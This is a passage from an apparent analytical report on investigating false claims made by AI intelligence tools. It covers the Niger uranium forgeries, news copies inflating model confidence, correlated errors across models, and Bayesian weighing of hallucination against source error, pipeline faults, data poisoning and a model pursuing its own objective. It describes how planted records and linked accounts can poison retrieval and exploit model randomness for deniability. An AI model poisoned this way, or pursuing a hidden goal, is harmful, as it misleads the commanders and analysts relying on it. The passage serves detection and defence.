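The formula treats every pair of sources as equally correlated, and it does not give the probability that a claim is true. Measuring ρ requires many past cases with known answers. Researchers have these for language models, but an agency rarely has them for its informants and intercepts, so it would have to estimate ρ for the *Corvina* by judgement.

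### The Niger documents

Before the US invaded Iraq in 2003, the CIA had three reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, one from October 2001 described an agreement to ship several tons, and one from February 2002 gave the agreement's purported verbatim text. All three came from the same foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's.

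The CIA then sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state and would have known of one. But he also described meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and assuming that it wanted to discuss uranium. Most analysts thought Wilson's trip made the original reports more credible, according to *Niger Conclusions*, a chapter of the US Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report. They treated a meeting that led to no sale as support for a report of a signed deal.

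In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the supposed deal. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted them that month, but the CIA's analysts did not obtain copies until several months later. When the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, received them, it immediately concluded that they were forgeries. The documents contained forged signatures, misspelled words and the date "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

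The same errors appeared in the text the CIA had received in February 2002, which showed that the earlier reporting rested on the forgeries. CIA officials later said that after the invasion began, the agency withdrew two of the reports and reissued the third with a warning.

Britain had made a similar claim about uranium from Africa. The Los Angeles Times (2004) published excerpts from a British inquiry, which found that the government had intelligence from several sources and did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment. The forgery therefore explains the CIA's reports but not necessarily Britain's. Britain's intelligence could still have come from the forged documents, though, because the CIA had received their contents long before it saw them.

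### How AI tools multiply one source

Copies are common in the open-source material that analytic tools use. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% nearly duplicated an article from another outlet. This is a low estimate because the sample left out many of the matching articles. Most copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or licensed content.

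The researchers then tested whether language models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They invented 80 false claims about fictional people and showed each model either one report of a claim or three identical reports from different outlets. With three reports instead of one, the share of claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Meta's small Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for Microsoft's phi4. It rose from 64% to 76% for Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference that could be due to chance.

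Telling the models that the reports were reprints of one wire story barely helped the two small ones, which still accepted 74% and 82% of the claims, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none. Llama accepted no claims when all three copies carried the same outlet's name, but a network like Pravda, with about 150 sites, can publish each copy under a different name.

Secret reporting can multiply in the same way. If three offices each ask a tool to summarise one cable about the *Corvina*, the next search may return three documents that appear to agree. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that read a shared feed. The groups accepted a rumour more than half the time, both by majority vote and when a judge model with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

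A second AI pass, like the one in the Chinese ship case, can also make a draft look confirmed without adding evidence.

### Tracing reports to a common origin

Suppose the ten reports about the *Corvina* are five web pages, three AI summaries, an intercepted message and an earlier intelligence report. Investigators can start by grouping documents with similar text. The five web pages share the same wording, and the oldest is a listing on a shipping site. The three summaries and the intelligence report all cite the intercepted message.

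That leaves the listing and the message. In the message, a broker tells a colleague what the ship is carrying. If he misspells the owner's name in the same way as the listing, he probably read it there, just as shared errors tied the CIA's reports to the Niger forgeries. In that case, the ten reports have one origin. Agencies have good reason to mix secret and public material because, according to Homeland Security News Wire, analytic tools generally work better with more data. But when the two are mixed, an intercept that repeats a web page can look like separate confirmation.

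Software can help detect whether articles share a source. Metales and colleagues' program, which looks for shared runs of words, matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that AI models had reworded. For reworded copies, they measured how many of the names in a later article were missing from the earlier one, since a copy usually adds fewer new names than a report based on separately gathered facts. This measure separated AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly but recognised only 17% of ordinary articles that shared a source.

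Grouping copies also protects the model. When the researchers inserted false claims into real articles, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of them. When it saw only one report from each group, it accepted 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewrites. Its acceptance of true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points. The method does not detect outlets that agree on a lie without copying one another.

Scholars of hadith, the reported sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, examine the chain of people who passed each saying on. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes software that borrows this approach. The software raises its rating of a claim only if another chain supports the claim, and gives no credit if the chains share an original source or a family of AI models. It passed all eight tests designed to trick it into giving undeserved credit, but most of the chains in those tests were artificial. An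 agency can use this method only if each document records where its claims came from.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Models often make the same mistakes, so asking a second model may not provide a separate opinion. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

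Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been above 99.9%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a higher correlation among three leading models of 2026 from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports similar results for models checking product descriptions.

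| Models | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| 21 combinations of model and instructions (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 of 21 |
| Five small open models, each with two kinds of instructions (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |

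The small models in the last row made the most independent errors but were right only 63% of the time, compared with 92% for the three leading models.

Kim and colleagues found that models were more likely to share errors if they had the same developer or underlying design, or were similar in size. Accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and designs differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found strongly correlated errors in forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It suggests this is because the companies train on much of the same public internet, adjust their models using human ratings and use similar designs, but it did not test which of these matters most.

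Models from different companies can also have a hidden connection. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. An agency should therefore compare models' answers before relying on one to check another. Tieman and Markou (2026) did this for 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by measuring how well software could compress their answers together. The pairs that wrote most differently shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs.

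Models may be less likely to invent the same detail than to pick the same wrong option from a short list. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined the names of software packages that models made up. On average, two models shared only 22% of their combined invented names. If two models that have seen no records both name the same obscure factory as the source of the *Corvina*'s cargo, investigators should look for a text that both could have learned it from.

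### What a second model can reveal

A second model is most useful for catching errors that only the first model makes. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), AI reviewers checked proposed solutions to an unsolved mathematical problem. On three of twelve occasions, a Gemini model approved a solution that a GPT model rejected. If Gemini had been the only reviewer, each of these approvals would have led to the announcement of a breakthrough.

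Having a model review its own answers is a weaker check than having a different model review them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, and every one was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. In tests with small models, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that, in most pairings, a second, more accurate model detected errors better than repeated samples from the first.

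What agreement shows depends on which records the second model sees.

| What the second model receives | What agreement makes less likely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same records | An invention or hidden goal peculiar to the first model | The records, or a misreading that both models share |
| Fresh copies from the original issuers | A pipeline fault since collection as well | A forgery or mistake in the originals |
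| Records it finds in separate databases | A record missing from the first tool's store | A common origin behind both databases |
| No records | Very little about one freighter's voyage | A false claim in both models' training text |

Two models that read the same forged manifest will probably agree. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) instructed a model to answer only from the passages supplied. When the passages were true but irrelevant, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without any passages. A model under this instruction would probably repeat the forgery even if it could have answered correctly without it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that giving the same misinformation to a group of models lowered its scores by 0.14 to 0.47, while taking three samples instead of one changed them by at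 most 0.04.

Different models can also misread a correct record in the same way. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions. In one case, all four gave an energy per mole, the usual unit, but the answer key expected it per gram. Several models might assume that "separators" means uranium equipment if the question mentions enrichment. Investigators should therefore give the second model a neutral question and withhold the first model's answer.

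Human reviewers also lack independence when they rely on the same material as the analysts they are checking. In 2002 the CIA asked a panel of centrifuge experts to review its view that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The panel agreed, but it told Senate investigators that it had worked mainly from "a stack of documents provided by the CIA", along with a briefing from the Energy Department, which disagreed with the CIA. CIA analysts now think the tubes were most likely for rockets.

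### Ranking the checks

The checks below run from least to most independent.

| Check | What it shares with the original answer | Measured correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Another answer from the same model | The model and the records | 0.91 |
| Another model from the same developer | The records and much of the training | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| A model from another developer | The records and probably much of the training text | 0.34 to 0.59 |
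| A person who reads the records without seeing the answer | The records | Not measured |
| A search of separate databases | Possibly a common origin | Not measured |
| Another witness, such as the factory that packed the crates | Possibly an interest in the same lie | Not measured |
| A different collection method, such as imagery against documents | Very little | Not measured |

The figure for repeated answers comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), which tested 15 open models on estimating quantities that are hard to look up. Thirty answers from one model counted as 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models counted as 1.65. The other figures come from different tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. In fact, Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different developers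 were about as correlated as models from the same developer. The order of the last four rows is based on reasoning about what the checks share.

Satellite imagery is a strong check because someone who forges a manifest must also change what the images show. Images of crates leaving a dairy equipment factory would be strong evidence against a claim that the shipment held centrifuge parts, although they could not show what was inside the crates. The person who interprets the images should not know what the manifest lists.

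A check helps only if its result reaches the people relying on the claim. In November 2002 an American defence agency reported that uranium bound for Iraq was in a warehouse in Benin. An officer went there a month later and saw only what looked like bales of cotton, but the military's human intelligence service did not report this until February 2003. After the Niger documents proved to be forgeries, the Defense Intelligence Agency still cited the warehouse report as corroboration.

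### Time pressure and checking habits

The most independent checks usually take longest. A second model can answer in seconds, but a port may take days to send its original manifest, and a satellite may not have photographed the dock. Even checking an answer's twelve claims against the cited records, at five minutes each, takes an hour.

Military operations leave much less time for checking. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,000 or more targets that American forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran would have taken about 167 hours, a full day's work for seven people working around the clock. An agency has to reserve its slow checks for claims that would justify an irreversible action, such as a strike or a boarding. The claim about the Chinese ship's cargo was one of these, but officials examined it more closely only when the operation was well under way.

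No public data appear to show how often intelligence analysts check AI answers against the original records. The known cases suggest that people sometimes trust the tool to do the checking, as some Central Command staff did when they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. But analysts also skipped checks before they had these tools. In January 2003 the CIA was still answering officials' questions about uranium from Africa without having tested whether the Niger documents were genuine. All these cases became public because something went wrong, so they cannot show how common skipped checks are.

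An agency could use its own logs to measure how often analysts check answers against the cited records, by counting how often they open a record before passing on an answer. The count would overstate checking, because an analyst can open a manifest, see the right ship's name and close it without reading the cargo list.

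## Weighing the evidence to name a cause

Suppose a check raises doubts about the report that the *Corvina* is carrying centrifuge parts. The agency can decide within minutes, on slight evidence, whether to withdraw the report. Deciding what caused the false claim can take months and needs much stronger evidence. If the agency waits for a diagnosis before withdrawing the report, commanders may act on the claim in the meantime.

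### Withdrawing the report

The case for withdrawal depends on how likely the claim is to be false and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the claim is false, L the harm of leaving a false report in circulation, and W the harm of withdrawing a true one. The agency should withdraw the report when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W, which is the same as:

p > W / (W + L)

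If leaving a false report in circulation would do 20 times as much harm as withdrawing a true one (an invented figure), withdrawal does less expected harm when the probability that the report is false exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. An analyst who is 90% sure the report is right should still agree to withdraw it, because a 10% chance that it is false is above that threshold.

The threshold is higher when delay could do more harm. If the ship will reach an Iranian port in three hours and may really be carrying centrifuge parts, withdrawing a true report could do almost as much harm as leaving a false one in place, so the threshold approaches 50%. The agency can reduce this harm by keeping aircraft near the ship while it checks, so that withdrawing a true report loses only a little time.

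The formula doesn't include the cause, so the withdrawal notice should list the claim as doubtful and its cause as unknown. If the notice attributes the claim to a hallucination and investigators later find a forged manifest, readers will have kept trusting other records from the same site. The notice also has to reach every database that holds the report, or other tools will keep retrieving it.

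### The order of the tests

Four groups can run tests: the analyst, the tool owner (the office that runs the tool), the model's seller, and counterintelligence staff, who look for foreign spying and deception. The times below are rough estimates.

| Step | Time needed | When the evidence may disappear | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the context, the store and the logs | Minutes | Within seconds, if the tool does not log contexts | Tool owner, though the analyst can save the conversation on screen |
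| Read the retrieved records to see whether any states the claim | Minutes to hours | When the store changes | Analyst, if cleared to see them |
| Repeat the question with the saved context | Under an hour | When the seller replaces the model | Tool owner |
| Remove the records, first all together and then one at a time | Under an hour | When the seller replaces the model | Tool owner |
| Compare the suspect record with its issuer's original | Hours to days | When the issuer changes its copy, perhaps within a day | Analyst, or the office that collected the record |
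| Process the original again and read the write logs | Days | When the tool owner deletes old logs or software | Tool owner, with counterintelligence staff if an intruder is possible |
| Ask matched questions and scan for backdoors | Weeks | When the seller withdraws the model | Tool owner for the questions, and whoever holds the parameters for the scan |
| Search the training data | Weeks | Rarely | Seller, if it developed the model |
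| Look for linked accounts and similar forgeries | Weeks to months | When someone deletes the accounts or pages | Counterintelligence staff |

The slowest test relies on some of the evidence that is easiest to lose. Counterintelligence staff may need months to link a set of accounts, and an adversary can delete them in an afternoon. Investigators should therefore save evidence for every test on the first day, even for tests they may never run. They should copy the shipping site's pages, ask the port for its original manifest, and ask the seller to keep the model version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise asking the model's provider for help early, because later updates make an incident harder to reproduce.

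Typing the question again does not replace rerunning the saved context, which the tool owner has to do. The analyst who wrote the report already believes one reading of the records, so a colleague who has not seen the tool's answer should read them too.

Asking outsiders for evidence can warn an adversary. If someone at the port forged the manifest, asking for the original reveals that the agency has noticed. Counterintelligence staff should therefore review the planned inquiries first. They may also want the forged page to stay online so they can watch who updates it. Leaving it up doesn't have to delay the repair, because the tool owner can block the record inside the tool.

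Quick tests often make slow ones unnecessary. If no record in the context mentions centrifuge parts, and the claim appears in only three of ten answers, the model probably made it up. A search for linked accounts is then worthwhile only if the tool's errors repeatedly implicate the same country or shipowner.

### A worked example

Most test results fit more than one cause. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, combines them. Investigators give each cause a starting probability, then estimate how likely each finding would be if that cause were the true one. These estimates are called likelihoods. For each cause, they multiply the starting probability by the likelihoods:

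probability of a cause = its product / the sum of the products for all the causes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose investigators repeat the question and find the claim about the *Corvina* in nearly every answer. The claim disappears when they remove one particular manifest, and that manifest matches the port's original.

| Cause | Starting probability | Claim repeats | Claim vanishes without one record | Record matches its original | Product | Result |
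|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.0171 | 9% |
| Honest source error | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.1026 | 55% |
| Pipeline fault | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0108 | 6% |
| Data poisoning | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.0547 | 29% |
| Own objective | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.0013 | 1% |

For honest source error, the product is 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.1026. The five products add up to 0.1866, so honest source error's share of the total is 0.1026 / 0.1866, or 55%.

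Hallucination starts as the most likely cause, at 60%. The repeated claim lowers it to 34%, because a model that is guessing usually varies its answers. Removing the manifest lowers it to 6%, leaving honest source error and pipeline fault at 37% each and poisoning at 20%. The comparison with the port's original then nearly rules out a pipeline fault, since most such faults would have changed the record. Hallucination rises slightly to 9%, because the record would match the original if the model had hallucinated.

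The three tests have identified the manifest as the bad record. The combined probability of honest source error and poisoning is now 84%, so the manifest was probably false before the agency collected it. That is enough reason to block it, recheck earlier answers that used it, and look at other records from the same site.

But the tests provide no evidence about whether someone lied. A clerk's slip and a forgery have the same likelihoods in all three columns, because a false manifest affects the model's output the same way whoever wrote it. Honest source error is therefore 15/8 times as likely as poisoning, as it was before the tests, and repeating the question would not change this.

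To distinguish poisoning from honest source error, investigators need evidence that is much more likely under poisoning. Suppose counterintelligence staff discover that linked accounts, all opened on the same day, posted similar false manifests for several other ships. The investigators give this finding a likelihood of 0.6 under poisoning and 0.05 under each of the other causes. The probability of poisoning then rises from 29% to 83%, and the probability of honest source error falls to 13%.

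The strength of this finding depends on the ratio of 0.6 to 0.05. Honest shipping agents also open several accounts at once and copy mistakes from one another. If such innocent links were common enough to raise the other four likelihoods from 0.05 to 0.3, the probability of poisoning would be only 45%, against 43% for honest source error. Before treating the accounts as suspicious, investigators should check how often ordinary accounts on the site show the same links.

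Even at a probability of 83%, about one accusation in six would be wrong. An agency can purge records on that evidence, but it should have much stronger proof before accusing anyone. Bayes' rule also doesn't help with attribution here, because linked accounts may show that somebody planted the manifests without showing which state, company or prankster did it.

### Changing the starting figures

Reasonable people could choose different starting probabilities. The table below varies them and keeps all the likelihoods from the example. These figures are also invented.

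| Starting assumption | Honest source error after three findings | Poisoning after three findings | Honest source error after four findings | Poisoning after four findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 55% | 29% | 13% | 83% |
| Poisoning 1%, hallucination 67% | 73% | 5% | 48% | 38% |
| Poisoning 20%, hallucination 48% | 39% | 52% | 6% | 93% |
| Honest source error 30%, hallucination 45% | 72% | 19% | 23% | 74% |
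| Hallucination 80%, all the others halved | 48% | 25% | 13% | 80% |

The starting probability assigned to hallucination matters little, because the first two tests are good at detecting it. But after the same three findings, the probability of poisoning can be anywhere from 5% to 52%, depending on the starting probability assigned to it.

The fourth finding multiplies the odds of poisoning relative to honest source error by 12. If honest source error starts at 15%, poisoning is the more likely of the two after four findings as long as it started above 1.25%. An investigator who initially considered poisoning very unlikely could still accept the verdict, but one who considered it almost impossible could not.

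No public figures show how often poisoning and ordinary error each occur in intelligence tools. An agency could start from its own past cases, but these probably undercount poisoning because successful forgeries go unnoticed. It should also adjust for the subject, since adversaries have more reason to lie about a freighter near a war zone than about a dairy's tax return. Investigators should write down their starting figures before they see any results, and report how the answer changes under other reasonable figures.

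### Tests that overlap

Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if, for a given cause, one finding does not make another more likely. Tests of the same model on the same records often break this condition. In the example, if investigators repeated the question in the morning and again in the afternoon and counted the results as two findings, the probability of hallucination would fall from 9% to 3%. But they would have learned almost nothing new from the second test, because a model that makes a stable mistake in the morning will usually make it again in the afternoon.

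A less obvious overlap could change the verdict. Suppose the manifest lists only "separators", and the model consistently takes this to mean uranium equipment. The claim then repeats, but disappears when investigators remove the manifest. If 40% of the hallucinations that pass the repetition test also depend on one record, instead of the 10% in the example, the final probability of hallucination is 29%, about the same as that of poisoning in the original calculation.

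An investigator can resolve this doubt in a minute by checking whether the manifest mentions centrifuge parts. The example leaves this test out to keep the arithmetic short, but investigators should not. For other overlapping tests, they can treat both results as one finding and ask how often each cause would produce the pair.

### Adversaries who imitate ordinary errors

A competent forger will try to make a forgery look like a mistake. For example, an adversary could fill in a port's genuine cargo form but enter the goods code listed next to the correct one. If anyone noticed, the port would apologise for a clerical error.

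An adversary can also exploit the randomness of language models, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun note can provide plausible deniability. A planted record that only hints at centrifuges might produce the false claim in three answers out of ten, which would look like hallucination if an analyst relied on the repetition test alone.

The likelihoods therefore depend on which adversary investigators have in mind. Suppose they search for linked accounts and find none. A careless amateur would leave links 60% of the time, so finding none lowers the probability of poisoning from 29% to 15% in the example. But if the adversary is a careful professional service that would leave links only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 28%.

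The clerk's other work is a better test. Someone who miscodes goods by accident should also miscode furniture and fruit. If the clerk's only errors in two years all concern ships that American forces might board, an accident becomes much harder to believe. A forger would have to plant many ordinary errors months in advance to defeat this test.

### People who prefer one verdict

Most of the people who can run the tests have a stake in the result. The analyst who wrote the report looks better if a skilled forger deceived everyone than if nobody read a genuine manifest. The tool owner would rather find a bad record than a fault in the tool. The office that recruited the source would rather blame the model. Counterintelligence staff are employed to find adversaries, and the tool's seller wants to keep its customers. After the Minab strike, Palantir pointed to the underlying data, and the published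 account of that case largely supports its explanation.

Leaders can have reasons to favor either poisoning or ordinary error as the explanation. Blaming a foreign plot makes a blunder look less foolish, while blaming a software error avoids a confrontation with another state. Leaders may also prefer to blame one analyst or one chatbot rather than their own instructions. According to the Indian Express, some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce and share information faster. If the people who set that pace lead the investigation, they might give little attention to its role.

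Critics have interests too. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, wrote to President Trump about his use of chatbots. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they cited the Chinese ship and the Minab strike as examples of AI misuse. They asked whether the school had been hit on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot", but in the published account the main failure was an outdated record in a target database. Investigators who accepted the lawmakers' description could spend their time on the wrong system.

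People with a stake in the outcome can most easily influence it through the starting probabilities, because raising the probability of poisoning from 1% to 20% looks modest but makes the final probability ten times higher after three findings. People who did not build, buy or use the tool should therefore set the starting probabilities. Someone other than the tool owner should also sort the repeated answers, without knowing which one misled the analyst. If an agency punishes every analyst who reports an AI error, analysts will soon report few errors to investigate.

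### The Chinese ship

Officials eventually made the right decision and called off the boarding. Public evidence about the cause is much weaker. Nearly all of the many press accounts retell Lillis and Cohen, so they count as roughly one source.

Only the second step in the table has a public result, and it is incomplete. The Indian Express reports that more experienced analysts checked the underlying information and caught the mistake. If they read the same records as the chatbot and found no nuclear components in them, a false record is an unlikely cause. This result would fit a hallucination. It would also fit a pipeline fault if the reviewers read the originals and the chatbot received garbled copies.

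Under Bayes' rule, the probability of each cause depends on what the reviewers read. This example uses the same starting probabilities as before, along with the chance, also invented, that reviewers would find no support for the claim under each cause: 0.9 for hallucination, 0.1 for honest source error, 0.7 for a pipeline fault, 0.1 for poisoning and 0.9 for a model pursuing its own objective. If they find no support, the probability of hallucination rises from 60% to 79%, a pipeline fault stays at 15%, and poisoning falls to 1%. But if the reviewers caught the error with different evidence, such as a photograph of the cargo, that finding would fit all five causes about equally well, and hallucination would stay near 60%.

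Press accounts disagree about whether the analyst or the chatbot gathered the records. If the analyst pasted in the text, it passed through few steps that could have garbled it, so a pipeline fault is less likely. If software fetched the records, investigators also need its search log.

Nobody has published the result of any other test. It is not public whether the chatbot repeated the claim when asked again, whether the claim depended on one record, whether the manifest matched the shipper's original, or whether anyone looked for tampering or planted pages. Outsiders can't run their own tests because the model's name isn't public. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that there is no information on which checks the report passed before it reached the people preparing the operation. It is also unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had misread anything.

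Some of this evidence should still exist. According to FedScoop, the National Archives, which sets rules for federal records, said agencies should keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them to make decisions. An exchange that led to aircraft being launched would seem to qualify. But a saved question and answer would not be enough to name a cause without the records that the chatbot received.

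The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the chatbot "made up a conclusion". Hallucination is the most likely cause on the public evidence, and one of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. But that source may have used "hallucination" loosely, and no published test rules out a bad record. For anyone outside the government, the right verdict is that the cause is undetermined but probably hallucination.

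### When "undetermined" is the right verdict

Investigators should report the cause as "undetermined" when the leading causes predict the same findings and the evidence that could separate them is lost or inaccessible. They should also do so when the leading cause depends on which reasonable starting figures they use, as it does after three findings in the *Corvina* example.

Uncertainty alone does not justify calling a case undetermined. If one cause is 95% likely under every reasonable assumption, that verdict only spares someone embarrassment. The verdict is also premature if nobody has run an available test that could settle the matter.

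The verdict should be as specific as the evidence allows. After three findings, investigators could report that the *Corvina*'s manifest was probably false at its origin, that the model probably reported it accurately, and that they do not know whether anyone falsified it on purpose. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical example, a financial firm gives each claim in its report its own confidence level. The researchers also recommend documenting the evidence that investigators could not reach, so that readers do not mistake a test nobody could run for one that found nothing.

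The agency can start repairs before it knows the cause. It can block the manifest, look for other manifests from the same accounts and require a person to check claims about cargo, since these steps are cheap and would help against several causes. Retraining a model or dropping a source is expensive and can wait, as can accusing a government. The agency should keep the evidence and set a date to review it, because linked accounts may be discovered a year later when they plant something else.

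Investigators should count unsolved errors as undetermined in their statistics. If they file every unsolved error under hallucination, the next investigation will start from figures that are too high for hallucination and too low for poisoning, and the next forgery will be harder to recognise.
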